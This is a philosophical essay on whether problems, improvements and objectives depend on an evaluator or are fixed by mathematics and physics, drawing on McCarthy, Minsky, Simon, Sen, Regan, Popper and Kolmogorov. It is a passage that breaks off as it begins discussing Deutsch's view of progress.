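# Whether problems, improvements and objectives depend on an evaluator, and what this means for optimisation without a human benchmark

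## What is meant by a problem, an improvement and an objective

Optimisation means searching for the option that ranks highest by some rule, as when someone looks for the shortest route or the cheapest bridge that will carry a load. The search is a task for mathematics and engineering, but where the rule comes from is a philosophical question with two broad answers. On the evaluator-relative view, problems and improvements exist only relative to the concerns of some evaluator, meaning anyone or anything whose concerns or criterion rank outcomes as better or worse. On the fixed-objective view, mathematics or physics fixes some objectives independently of any evaluator. The dispute matters in practice to builders of artificial intelligence, who now train programs to look for better answers without a human answer to copy or a human score to beat, which makes it less obvious what "better" means.

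Both views lean on the word "problem", which psychologists and computer scientists have defined in quite different ways.

### Problems

The psychologists' definition goes back to Karl Duncker. *Problem Solving As a Sufficient Condition of the Creative Process* quotes his 1945 statement that a living creature has a problem when it has a goal and does not know how to reach it. Both conditions are necessary. Most adults who want the value of 239 − 14 have only a task, because they know the rules of subtraction, but a preschooler who wants the same number has a problem. In *Problem Solving*, Öllinger and Goel (2010) give the example of 3 × 4, which is no problem for most adults but is one for a seven-year-old who is learning to multiply. A two-year-old cannot even recognise it as a problem, because the child does not understand the question.

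In 1972, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon kept the core of this idea, which is wanting something without knowing at once which actions will get it, and restated it in terms that suit a computer. Their scheme, as Öllinger and Goel describe it, has an initial state, a goal state, operators that turn one state into another, and evaluation functions that estimate whether a step leads closer to the goal.

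Computer scientists also wanted a definition that left the solver out. John McCarthy wrote a paper in 1952, published in 1956, partly to clarify what "problem" means, as he recalled in *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982). The paper, *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, calls a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run for ever. A computer can carry out any such test, so solving a well-defined problem amounts to running a function *f* backwards from a wanted output *r* to find an input *n* for which *f*(*n*) = *r*. If *f* squares its input and *r* is 1,369, the answer is 37. Finding 37 takes some searching, even though one multiplication is enough to check it. A test that is itself a program, such as a proof checker or a suite of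 software tests, is a verifier.

The same idea appears in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the field's founding document, and in Minsky's 1961 paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Minsky observed that well-defined problems are in one sense trivial, because a blind search through all the possibilities will eventually find a solution if one exists. But the search can take impractically long. Minsky estimated that a complete search would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> move choices for checkers and 10<sup>120</sup> for chess. McCarthy compared the method to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays in some order. If there is no solution, the search may never stop, since no program can determine in every case that none exists.

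The two definitions differ once the solver learns something. When the preschooler learns to subtract, there is no longer a problem in Duncker's sense, but there is still one in McCarthy's, because the test has not changed. *On the nature of problems* (Borasi, 1986) helps explain the difference by separating the set of suitable solutions from the methods of approach. Duncker's definition depends on which methods the solver has, while McCarthy's requires only a way to recognise suitable solutions. Problems therefore depend on somebody almost by definition in Duncker's sense. Whether they do in McCarthy's sense is an open question, because a test has to come from somewhere and his definition does not specify where.

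Many worthwhile problems have no such test. McCarthy conceded that a problem may have more or less satisfactory answers, with no way of deciding in reasonable time whether a given answer can be improved. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) gives the standard example of an architect designing a house. At the outset, the architect has no definite criterion for testing a design, let alone a mechanical procedure for applying one, but usually has some sense that one sketch is better than another.

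### Improvements, objective functions and proxies

A criterion is a rule for ranking outcomes as better or worse, and an improvement is a change to a state that ranks higher under a stated criterion. Philosophers of science likewise treat progress as a normative concept, which needs standards to distinguish an advance from a mere change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* reports that the historian George Sarton thought in 1936 that "progress" had a definite meaning only in science, and that philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s came to question whether it had one even there.

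Improvement has weaker requirements than a well-defined problem. Minsky imagined a comparator, a device that picks the better of any two trial outcomes. The comparator defines no goal, so it does not make a problem well-defined. But if its choices are transitive, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, then "progress" has a meaning. A programmer can then set the machine to do the best it can within a time limit, without knowing what the best possible outcome is or whether one exists.

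Attaching a number to every candidate is often more convenient. A criterion that does this is an objective function, and to optimise is to look for the candidate with the largest number, or the smallest if smaller is better. Minsky described the basic method for a machine with adjustable inputs *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>n</sub> and a score *E* for which nobody has a formula. The machine nudges each input a little, estimates how fast *E* changes (the slope ∂*E*/∂*X*<sub>i</sub>), takes a step in the direction of steepest rise, and repeats until *E* stops rising. This "hill-climbing" is attractive because the work of finding the direction grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The machine may stop on a minor peak, but Minsky thought plateaus were often a worse problem, because small steps there leave the score unchanged and the machine wanders.

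The definition of an evaluator has to allow for things as well as people. The Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference work on cybernetics, treats a thermostat as an agent whose goal is a certain temperature. It is debatable whether the goal belongs to the thermostat or to whoever set the dial, but the thermostat operates by a criterion either way.

Asking for the best answer is usually much harder than asking for an acceptable one. Take the sliding puzzle with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty space that Pizlo, in *Problem Solving*, uses as an example. If the goal is only to reach the target arrangement, a glance at the board is test enough. If the goal is to reach it in the fewest moves, someone must also rule out every shorter sequence, and the legal moves lead to 16!/2, or about ten trillion, arrangements. (They lead to only half of the conceivable ones. Promoters once offered a large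 prize for undoing a swap of two tiles by legal moves, which made for a problem with a perfect test and no solution.)

A proxy is a measurable score that people use in place of the intended criterion when that criterion is impractical to apply. As Simon noted, the "best move" in chess is well-defined in principle, but no program can follow every line to the end of the game. Programmers therefore have it maximise an approximate evaluation function, and the move with the top score may be far from the move that wins. Minsky explained why such approximations are so common. A machine that has to assess immediately whether a method is worth trying cannot wait for a remote outcome, so it must use an approximation, with some risk of error.

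Human solvers face the same risk. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. According to Öllinger and Goel, most people given three discs first put the smallest on the middle peg, because leaving the target peg clear for the largest disc seems to bring them closer to the goal. This move is wrong, and they have to backtrack later.

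### One battery, two owners

A manufacturer replaces a 300-gram battery that runs for 10 hours with a 420-gram one that runs for 12 hours at the same steady load.

| | Old battery | New battery | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 10 hours | 12 hours | up 20% |
| Weight | 300 g | 420 g | up 40% |
| Minutes per gram | 2.0 | about 1.7 | down 14% |

One customer's sensor sits on a desk, so he judges the battery only by how long it runs between charges, and he sees an improvement. Another customer flies a drone, which has to carry its battery, so she judges it by minutes per gram. She sees a deterioration, because that figure falls from 2.0 (600 minutes divided by 300 grams) to about 1.7 (720 minutes divided by 420 grams). If the new battery had weighed 360 grams, she would have been indifferent, and if it had weighed less than that, she too would have seen an improvement.

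Her ratio is itself a proxy for the flight time she wants, which also depends on how much harder the motors must work to lift the extra weight.

Conflicts of this kind are common. *Complex problem solving* lists multiple and often contradictory goals among the agreed features of a complex problem, and its examples include setting up a mobile phone and managing a corporation. The battery example differs only in that two different people hold the goals, which makes it easier to see where the disagreement lies.

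### Three questions inside the word "relative"

Someone who remarks that the new battery is better "only relative to" the sensor's owner could have any of three questions in mind.

One question is whether the new battery beats the old under a given criterion, which is a matter of arithmetic. The two owners agree on the facts about both batteries, so the drone's owner can accept that the new one is better on hours, and the sensor's owner can accept that it is worse on minutes per gram.

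Another question, a historical one, is who or what chose the criterion. The sensor's owner may have chosen hours himself, or a purchasing department may have written them into a form years ago. This doesn't affect which battery lasts more hours.

The two views disagree about whether any ranking exists before a criterion is chosen. Before either customer compares the batteries, one already measures 10 hours and 300 grams, and the other 12 hours and 420 grams. A defender of fixed objectives need not claim that these measurements already rank one battery above the other, since the view doesn't require every case to have an order in advance.

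People confuse these questions with one another. The result under a criterion is not necessarily a matter of opinion just because a person chose the criterion. The result can be a mathematical truth, but that does not show that the criterion itself comes from mathematics.

McCarthy faced the question about prior rankings when he tried to define what makes one problem-solving machine more efficient than another. If machine A never needs more steps than machine B on any problem, then A is at least as efficient, and nobody has to decide which problems matter most. If A is also faster on some problems, it dominates B. One option dominates another when it is at least as good under every criterion in a given class and better under some. A 12-hour battery weighing 290 grams would dominate the old one for everybody who likes long life and low weight. But McCarthy also showed that no machine is as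 fast as every other on every problem, because a crude machine that always guesses the same number is very fast whenever that number is right. He tried to define a single overall score as a weighted sum of steps across problems, but this had mathematical difficulties too.

Something can be relative without being arbitrary. Baghramian and Carter (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism, explain dependence as co-variance, meaning that one thing is relative to another if changing the second changes the first. In this sense, justice might be relative to local norms, and a temperature reading is relative to the scale. They note that philosophers do not usually count the temperature reading as a case of relativism, because the doctrine interests them mainly as a way of dealing with deep disagreements about values, knowledge or what exists.

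The battery example falls between the thermometer and justice. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same room, but they always rank two rooms in the same order of warmth. Ranking the batteries by hours and by minutes per gram gives different orders. The choice of measure can therefore change what counts as an improvement, which a choice of temperature units cannot do. Each order is still as easy to check as a thermometer reading, and an owner can be wrong about it. Relativists about knowledge similarly treat claims about what someone knows as true or false relative to a standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* contrasts them with expressivists, who take such claims to express attitudes.

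The choice of a criterion need not be arbitrary either. If the drone's owner judged batteries by hours alone, she would keep buying heavier ones until the drone could no longer take off. Hours are the wrong criterion given what she wants, and she could find that out.

The term "evaluator-relative" has a narrower meaning in moral philosophy than it does here. Amartya Sen proposed that the value of an outcome may depend on the position of the person judging it, and Regan (1983) argued against him in *Against Evaluator Relativity*. The view discussed here covers batteries and theorems as well as right and wrong.

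### Three roles for a human benchmark

A human benchmark is human input used to choose the goal, to provide examples or judgements, or to set the standard for scores. Suppose the drone's owner has a program design her next battery. She chooses the goal by telling it to raise minutes per gram, engineers provide their past designs as examples, and someone compares its best design with the best that a human team has produced.

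She could leave out the engineers' designs and have the program try variations in a simulator, keeping whichever scored higher. She would still be the one choosing minutes per gram as the objective, and she could still compare the result with the human team's battery. Or she could stop using the human team's battery as the comparison, and instead compare each design with the program's previous one or with the most energy that the materials could hold in theory. That would change how she measures success, but not what the program learned from or its objective.

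Her own role is the hardest to remove. She might decline to name a goal, hand over thousands of existing batteries, and let the program infer what their designers were trying to achieve. But the goal would still come from people, through the examples they made. A developer who says a system was trained "without human data" has ruled out human examples, and perhaps human judgements, but has not said who chose the goal or whether anyone measured the results against what people can do.

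## The case that problems and progress depend on an evaluator

The two battery owners disagreed about the new battery because they wanted different things from it. The evaluator-relative view extends this to all problems and improvements, and the argument for it is short:

1. A problem is a gap between how things are and how someone or something wants them to be.
2. Only an evaluator wants things to be one way rather than another.
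3. So a state of affairs that no evaluator cares about contains no problem.
4. A change is progress if it narrows such a gap, and decline if it widens one.
5. So a change in a state of affairs that no evaluator cares about is neither progress nor decline.

Here, "want" and "care" have a weak sense, in which even a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees. Whether a machine's criterion can ever be its own is a separate question.

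An evaluator can be far away from the problem. Suppose a boulder rolls into a crater on a lifeless moon. If an astronomer on Earth hoped to photograph the crater floor, she has a problem. If nobody anywhere cares, nothing has gone wrong or right. If engineers later pick the crater as a landing site, the boulder becomes a problem even though it hasn't moved.

The conclusions follow from the premises, so a critic has to reject a premise. On McCarthy's definition, a problem is well defined if there is a test for solutions, even if nobody wants the answer. Karl Popper held that mathematics contains problems before anyone discovers them. Defenders of the argument answer that a test nobody wants to pass is only a specification. Their best evidence is cases where a problem appears or disappears while the specification stays the same.

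### What turns a situation into a problem

Gene Agre's *The Concept of Problem* (1982), an analysis of the everyday word, lists undesirability among the conditions for calling something a problem. The philosopher Thomas Nickles proposed in 1981 that a problem consists of constraints on the solution plus a demand that somebody find it. McCarthy's test covers the constraints but not the demand.

Artificial intelligence research has also mostly left out the evaluator. Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, complains that automated planning programs work on puzzles. For sixty years, researchers have represented a planning problem much as Newell and Simon did, with an initial state, a goal and a set of possible actions. This representation doesn't include what is wrong with the initial state or why anyone would want the goal, and the reason stays "in the head of the researcher".

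Cox illustrates this with blocks world, a standard test domain in which a program restacks toy blocks. In one version the goal is to put block A on block B, and the only reason to do so is that a person supplied the goal. In another, the blocks form a house, and the program has to put a triangular block on top to keep out the rain. The two tasks are much the same for a planner, but a leaking house is a problem for whoever lives in it.

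Even the missing roof isn't always a problem. A house without a roof is just unfinished while the weather is dry, the builder lives elsewhere and the furniture is in storage. Once the builder moves the furniture in, the next rain will ruin it. *On the nature of problems* lists a problem's context separately from its formulation, and the roof is a good example of why, because the formulation "put a roof on this house" is the same before and after the furniture arrives.

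Cox defines a situation as a problem for an agent when it carries a significant risk that the agent will lose the ability to achieve its present or future goals, or to take particular actions. He applied this definition to a simulated underwater vehicle whose software had goals to clear mines from two areas of a harbour. On the way, the vehicle met two unexpected mines. One lay outside the shipping lane, so the software classed it as no problem for ships and steered round it. The other lay inside the lane, so the software added the goal of clearing it.

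The mine outside the lane threatened no ships, but the vehicle had to avoid it, so by Cox's definition it was arguably a problem for the vehicle but not for the shipping. The demonstration is weaker as evidence that a machine can find its own problems, because the people who designed the scenario supplied the concern for shipping. Cox also says he has not solved how to recognise problems independently.

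John Dewey argued in *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938) that a problem is more than a feeling in somebody's head, because the situation itself is doubtful. He thought that a person who feels doubt when nothing in the situation is unsettled has something wrong with him. When a fire alarm goes off in a crowded hall, the position of the exits is settled, but the position of the fire and the behaviour of the crowd are not, and this uncertainty is as real as the exits. Dewey also thought that an unsettled situation only becomes a problem when somebody starts to inquire into it, and that a situation always includes a living creature along with its surroundings. An empty hall on fire, with nobody who cares about it, would not be a problematic situation. Dewey therefore agrees that there are no problems without an evaluator, but he places the gap between the evaluator and the world rather than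 inside the evaluator.

Scientific problems look like a harder case, since scientists often think their questions come from nature. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan described an empirical problem as anything about the natural world that strikes people as odd or in need of explanation. What seems odd depends on what they already believe. Early members of the Royal Society believed sailors' stories about sea serpents, so how sea serpents behave was a problem for them. Conversely, Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in water, was familiar for most of the nineteenth century, but it was unclear which science should explain it. It became a serious difficulty for some theories only once a rival theory could account for it. Laudan grouped theories into research traditions, each with shared assumptions about what exists and how to study it. He thought that the problems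 scientists recognise, and the weight they give them, depend partly on their tradition.

A critic can fairly reply that the particles jiggled all along. Laudan would agree, because he thought that facts exist whether or not anybody knows them, while problems depend on somebody knowing about them. His examples show that the same facts can pose a problem within one tradition but not another. They don't show that scientists choose their problems freely, since a tradition that predicts the wrong result has a problem whether its members like it or not.

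In public policy, people disagree about what the problem is even when they all see something is wrong. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked" in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, no rule for when to stop working on it, and no true or false solutions, only better or worse ones. One of their examples is street crime, which different people blame on too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity. Each explanation points to a different remedy, so a planner who has chosen an explanation has already partly chosen the solution. There is therefore no neutral statement of the problem that everyone could accept before arguing about what to do.

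Simon's paper on ill-structured problems, published the same year, was not a reply to Rittel and Webber, but it suggests that the difficulty is less deep than they thought. Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. The architect in his example makes up for the missing test by recalling requirements one at a time, asking the client about others, and breaking the job into smaller parts such as the heating or the floor plan. Each part is well-structured enough while the architect is working on it.

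This is a good account of how a vague problem becomes a definite one, but the requirements still need a source. In Simon's example, they come from the architect and the client. *Concepts, structures, and goals*, a study of ill-defined problems in education, similarly holds that a problem is ill-defined when its essential concepts, relations or criteria are unspecified, underspecified, open-textured or intractable, so that the solver has to recharacterise them. Two architects may well finish with different tests, but each can then check a design against their own test without consulting anybody's wishes.

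### What makes a change better or worse

The argument also needs the claim that nothing is better or worse in itself. Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), gave a grammatical reason for believing something close to this. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by combining separate observations that it is good and that it is a car. Geach concluded that "good" works like "big". A big flea is not a big animal, and he thought that, similarly, nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad thing of some kind.

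Geach thought it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event, because "event" is too general a word to set a standard. The murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. If Geach is right, the boulder's fall on the moon is not a good or bad event either, until someone says what the boulder or the crater is supposed to be good for.

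But Geach supports this case only in part, because he also denied that whether something is good of its kind depends on anyone's tastes. Someone who understands cricket but doesn't care about it can still say what makes a good batting wicket. Calling a man a good burglar describes him without recommending him, and the description affects a choice only if the person choosing wants a burglar.

A supporter of the argument can accept most of this. Geach says that anybody who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't really know what the word means, so the noun implies a purpose, which belongs to the people who measure humidity. Some nouns imply several purposes. The sensor's owner and the drone's owner disagreed about what "a good battery" was, and specifying "a good drone battery" would have settled most of their disagreement. Geach's examples of a good eye and a good stomach are harder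 for the supporter to accommodate, because nobody designed eyes or stomachs for a purpose.

Critics have also pointed out that people call things bad without having any noun in mind. A person may think a nuclear missile is evil while admitting that it is an excellent missile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* describes a way of handling such remarks that goes back to Philippa Foot. On her account, calling a thing good without qualification is short for calling it "good for" someone the speaker doesn't mention. Similarly, the missile is bad for the people it is aimed at. This account fits the argument better than Geach's view does, though people who call the missile evil may feel that they are saying more than that.

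Biologists and philosophers of science have made a similar point about "progress". The biologist Francisco Ayala analysed progress as directional change plus a judgement that the later stages are better. Cave fish that lose their eyes over many generations have changed in a consistent direction, which is an improvement if the standard is saving energy and a loss if it is being able to see. Ayala thought a biologist can choose a standard and apply it rigorously. One standard he proposed was the ability to obtain and process information about the environment, by which animals have advanced further than plants. He did not claim that the facts of evolution require anyone to adopt it.

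Ilkka Niiniluoto, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on scientific progress, agrees that "progress" is a normative word, but his standard is closeness to the truth, which he takes to be the proper aim of science. Progress would then be normative without varying between evaluators. Ayala and Niiniluoto therefore give good support to the claim that progress requires a standard, but much less to the claim that an evaluator has to supply it.

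### Two fathers and four outcomes

Amartya Sen argued that two evaluators can rank the same state differently and both be right. In a 1982 essay, which he defended in a 1983 paper, he compared moral judgement to looking at a mountain. In Regan's summary, Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south and not from five miles to the east, and both statements may be objectively true. Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, developed this into a general idea of positional objectivity. For example, the moon looks small from the Earth, and this is positionally objective because anyone else standing here can confirm it.

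Sen thought that the same might hold for good and bad. Suppose two people share the same values, but one of them has committed a murder. Sen argued that the murderer may have reason to regard a world in which the victim is dead as worse than the other person does, because the murderer's own act is part of it.

Regan gives a less violent example that is easier to quantify. Jones has a son called Tommy, and Smith has a son called John. Suppose morality requires each father to count his own son's welfare double, which gives the two fathers different objective functions. Jones can give either 3 units of benefit to Tommy or 4 to John, and Smith can give either 3 to John or 4 to Tommy.

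| What the fathers do | Tommy gets | John gets | Jones's score | Smith's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each helps his own son | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Each helps the other's son | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Both help Tommy | 7 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Both help John | 0 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Jones scores each outcome by counting Tommy's benefit twice and John's once, and Smith does the reverse. When both fathers help Tommy, the outcome is the best of the four by Jones's function and the worst by Smith's. Neither father has made a mistake about the facts or the arithmetic, and if morality requires each to favour his own son, neither has made a moral mistake.

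Regan thinks that a morality of this kind has bad results. Whatever Smith does, Jones scores 2 points more by helping his own son, Tommy, and the same is true of Smith and his son, John. So each helps his own son and scores 9, when each could have scored 12 if they had helped each other's sons. Smith also has a reason to give Jones bad advice. If Jones asks him which boy to help, Smith scores higher by his own function if he recommends John, although he knows that Jones ought to help Tommy.

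These are reasons for not wanting a morality with a separate objective function for each person, but Regan accepts that such a morality is coherent. His more damaging criticism is of the comparison with Everest. The mountain looks different from the south and the east because different light reaches the eye, which explains how both judgements can be correct. When Tommy breaks his leg, and Jones thinks it a terrible thing while Smith thinks it a minor misfortune, nothing comparable to the light explains how both could be correct. Jones may have reason to care more about the leg than Smith does, but Regan doubts that this makes the injury itself worse from Jones's position.

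This criticism applies less to the battery owners. Hours and minutes per gram are different quantities, which explains how both owners can be right. It is much more doubtful that two moral rankings can both be correct, and defenders of the evaluator-relative view should not assume that Sen's example settles the question.

### Problems that nobody has noticed

A man with an undetected tumour surely has a problem. If problems began only when somebody noticed them, the doctor would create his problem by diagnosing the tumour.

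This is a serious objection to any account that requires awareness. Laudan's claim that unknown facts cannot be problems is more plausible for a research tradition than for a patient. But the numbered argument requires only that somebody wants something. The man wants to go on living and the tumour will prevent it, so there is a gap between how things are and how he wants them to be, even if he doesn't know it.

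Cox extends the point to goals that nobody has formed yet. When neighbours stop cutting their lawns and leave abandoned cars in the street, the value of a nearby house falls. Cox counts this as a problem for the owner even if she does not want to sell, because it limits her chances of selling if she ever wants to.

That seems right about the house, but the same reasoning could easily count too many things as problems. If it is enough that somebody might form a goal, the boulder in the crater was always a problem, because somebody might have wanted to land there. An empty crater would also be a problem, because somebody might have wanted a boulder. Every state of affairs would then contain endless problems, and the argument would hold only because it ruled nothing out as a problem.

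It is sensible to count only concerns that an evaluator has now or will have later. The owner of the house probably already cares about what it is worth, or about keeping her options open, even when she isn't thinking of moving. Buried waste that will start to leak in five thousand years is a problem if there will be people or animals for it to poison, or if somebody alive now minds, but not otherwise. Some people will find this hard to accept, which gives them a reason to doubt the premise that a problem is a gap between how things are and what somebody wants.

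### Evaluators who are wrong about their own concerns

People are often mistaken about their problems, although it may seem that evaluators could never be mistaken about problems that depend on them.

Many of these mistakes are about the facts. Sen imagines a terrified man who takes a rolled umbrella in someone's hand for a gun. The object is an umbrella, even though it looked like a gun to him and anyone who knew how frightened he was could understand why. The man wants to be safe and nobody is threatening him, so the problem he thinks he has doesn't exist. Under the argument, whether he has a problem depends on what he wants, not on what he believes about the umbrella.

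Mistakes about the purpose itself are more difficult. Suppose a lawyer works for years to become a partner in her firm and discovers, when she succeeds, that she only ever wanted her father's approval. It is hard to say whether not yet being a partner was a problem for her during those years. Dewey's distinction between prizing and appraisal, which *Evaluation as Practical Judgment* sets beside Sen's work on evaluation, helps here. To prize something is to hold it dear, while to appraise it is to judge its worth after looking into it. The lawyer prized the partnership, but would have appraised it differently if she had understood herself better.

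A defender of the evaluator-relative view can therefore say that her real problems depend on the concerns she would keep after a proper appraisal. This allows her to be wrong. The drawback is that the standard becomes what a better-informed version of her would want, rather than anything she wants at the time, and in some cases there may be no fact about what that is.

In his lecture, Sen warns against the opposite mistake of building every error into the description of the evaluator. If the description includes enough detail about a person's upbringing, fears and wish to conform, any judgement can count as correct "from that position". His example is a society that reserves skilled jobs for men, where many people come to believe that women lack the skills. He argues that living in such a society does not by itself make the belief objective, because other people who live there can and do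 take the opposite view. The evaluator-relative view would be true but useless if we described each evaluator in so much detail that nobody was ever wrong.

How much it matters that problems depend on evaluators is partly determined by whether proper appraisal would lead everyone to the same concerns. If it would, problems would still depend on evaluators in principle, but the choice of evaluator would make no difference.

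### Whether "good relative to" means anything

Mark Schroeder objects that talk of what is good relative to a person may be empty. His target is a moral theory that grew out of ideas like Sen's. Most people believe that Franz ought not to commit a murder even to stop Hans and Jens from committing one each. This belief is hard to reconcile with the view that people should always bring about the best outcome, because two murders seem worse than one. Ranking Franz's murder as worse than the other two together doesn't solve the problem. Hans is under the same prohibition, so his murder would have to be worse than Franz's and Jens's together, and both claims cannot be true on a single ranking. Some philosophers therefore give each person a separate ranking, and say that each should bring about whatever is best relative to him.

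Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, accepts that this works formally, but asks what the separate rankings are rankings of. Physicists could introduce "electron" as a purely theoretical term because electrons explained so much. If "good relative to Franz" is a theoretical term too, the word "good" adds nothing to it, and the theory could just as well be that people should bring about whatever is most "orange relative to" them. Nobody would find this rival theory, which Schroeder calls Orangeology, attractive, so the original theory's appeal must come from the ordinary meaning of "good".

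He then looks for an ordinary phrase that expresses the idea and finds none. "Good for" does not express it, because keeping a promise may be bad for Franz and still be what he ought to do, and because rain is good for trees, which are not agents. "Good from Franz's point of view" suggests that Franz believes it to be good. But Franz's murder is no worse than Hans's, so a point of view from which it is worse would be mistaken.

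*Good, Good For, and Good Relative To* (2016) is more optimistic about the phrase "good relative to". It agrees that the phrase differs from "good for", and explains it as good from a person's perspective, where the person's attitudes for and against things determine that perspective. This gives the phrase a definite meaning, but perhaps not the one moral philosophers wanted, since a murderer may have no attitude against his own murders.

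For batteries and bridges, the evaluator-relative view has a simpler answer. It can drop "good relative to" and say that one option ranks higher under a certain criterion, and that some evaluator uses or cares about that criterion. Both claims are easy to understand. The old battery delivers more minutes per gram than the new one, and the drone's owner wants more minutes per gram. Orangeology doesn't undermine her criterion, because she can explain why she wants longer flights, while nobody has explained why they would want more orange.

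The simpler answer gives up the claim that this is what people mean by "better". Schroeder points out that competent speakers have always understood "the best results" as the top of a single ranking, not of a different ranking for each person. When two people argue about whether a tax is good, they believe they are contradicting each other. If each were only reporting how the tax ranks by their own criterion, they could both be right.

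Often they have a real disagreement, because they share a criterion, such as the welfare of the country, and disagree about how the tax will affect it. When they share no criterion, a defender of the evaluator-relative view has to say that they are wrong to assume a single ranking. The numbered argument cannot establish this, because it assumes that a change is better only if it closes a gap between the world and what somebody wants. Someone who thinks mathematics or physics can supply the ranking will reject that premise.

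## The case that mathematics and physics fix some objectives

Defenders of fixed objectives argue that some problems exist regardless of what anybody wants. They point out that mathematics contained hard questions before anybody was curious about them, and that the laws of physics limit every machine in the same way, whoever builds it.

Both sides accept that facts don't depend on anyone's concerns, so defenders of this view must go further and find a case in which mathematics or physics makes something a problem, or ranks one state above another, before any evaluator supplies a criterion.

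### The primes that nobody planned

Popper (1968) argued in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, a lecture reprinted in *Objective Knowledge* (1972), that problems exist outside people's minds. He distinguished three "worlds": physical objects, states of mind, and the contents of thought, such as theories, arguments and problems. He thought that people produce the contents of the third world, but that these then have properties their makers neither intended nor control.

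Popper's standard example is the sequence of whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. He believed that people invented it. But whoever invents the sequence also gets odd and even numbers, and primes, which are the numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. The primes raise further questions. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. Either this holds for all such numbers or it fails for at least one, and no mathematician can influence which.

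Popper also imagined a computer that prints books of logarithms to fifty decimal places. People may never look at many of the figures, but each is still right or wrong. He required only that somebody could in principle understand them.

This is a strong case that answers can exist without anyone asking for them, but a weaker case that problems can. Arithmetic contains endless questions with fixed answers, such as whether the sum of two particular forty-digit numbers is divisible by 7, and people consider hardly any of them problems. If a possible inquirer were enough to make a question a problem, arithmetic would contain endless problems, as would the empty crater on the moon. A defender could say that Goldbach's conjecture matters more because it is connected to more of mathematics. That may well be true, but the defender would still have to explain why connections are the right measure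 of importance.

One of Popper's examples fits the evaluator-relative view at least as well as it fits his. Birds ignored a nesting box in his garden for years, until some blue tits began to build in it and then gave up. Popper said that whether a box is adequate is an objective question, even if no bird ever uses it. He was right, but the question is whether it is adequate for a blue tit that needs a nest, since an owl would need a different box.

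### Kolmogorov's problems

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov came closer to describing problems without mentioning anybody's wishes. Logicians had long studied how one truth follows from another. In *Zur Deutung der intuitionistischen Logik* (1932), he proposed to study in the same way how the solution of one problem follows from the solution of another.

He combined problems using the ordinary words of logic. If *a* and *b* are problems, then:

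- "*a* and *b*" is the problem of solving both;
- "*a* or *b*" is the problem of solving at least one of them;
- "*a* implies *b*" is the problem of solving *b*, given a solution to *a*;
- "not *a*" is the problem of deriving a contradiction from the assumption that *a* has a solution.

*Kolmogorov and the General Theory of Problems* (De Campos Sanz, 2024) illustrates implication with an example from Euclid's geometry. The problem is to find a point that is as far from A and from B as A and B are from each other. This reduces to drawing two circles, one centred on A that passes through B and one centred on B that passes through A, because the circles cross at such a point. The reduction holds whether or not anybody wants to find the point.

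Rodin (2023) points out in *Kolmogorov's Calculus of Problems and Its Legacy* that Kolmogorov explained "problem" and "solution" by example and never defined them. Two of his examples concern Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*<sup>n</sup> + *y*<sup>n</sup> = *z*<sup>n</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. One problem is to find numbers that satisfy the equation, and the other is to prove the theorem false. These problems differ even though "such numbers exist" and "the theorem is false" are equivalent statements. Finding the numbers would disprove the theorem, but someone might in principle disprove it by deriving a contradiction, without finding any numbers. (Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, so neither problem has a solution.) The same fact can therefore underlie two different problems, and it doesn't determine which one somebody is working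 on.

Rodin gives another case, the ancient problem of dividing an angle into three equal parts with ruler and compass. A solution could mean the pair of lines that divide the angle, or a general method of drawing them with the permitted tools. Every angle has such a pair of lines, but mathematicians have proved that there is no such method. Mathematics determines both answers, but somebody has to say which kind of solution they want, and a formal statement of a problem can differ from the one its writer had in mind.

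The grammar of Kolmogorov's examples may also still express wishes. De Campos Sanz observes that the main verb in each example is a command, such as "find", "prove" or "construct". Commands normally come from someone who wants something done. A defender of fixed objectives can answer that the command is only a manner of speaking, since the reductions hold without it. But removing the command from "find the point" leaves only a description of the point.

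Kolmogorov thought the fact that he had solved a problem was purely subjective and of no general interest, but that anyone intelligent enough to follow the solution would have to recognise it as correct. He also distinguished problems from propositions. A proposition can be true without anybody knowing it, but solving "*a* or not *a*" for every problem *a* requires a method that settles every problem. He remarked that readers who don't consider themselves omniscient will not count this as solved.

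### Progress by correcting errors

The physicist David Deutsch (2011) makes the bolder claim that progress itself is objective. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he says that solving a problem differs objectively from chronically failing to solve it, just as a true explanation differs from a false one.

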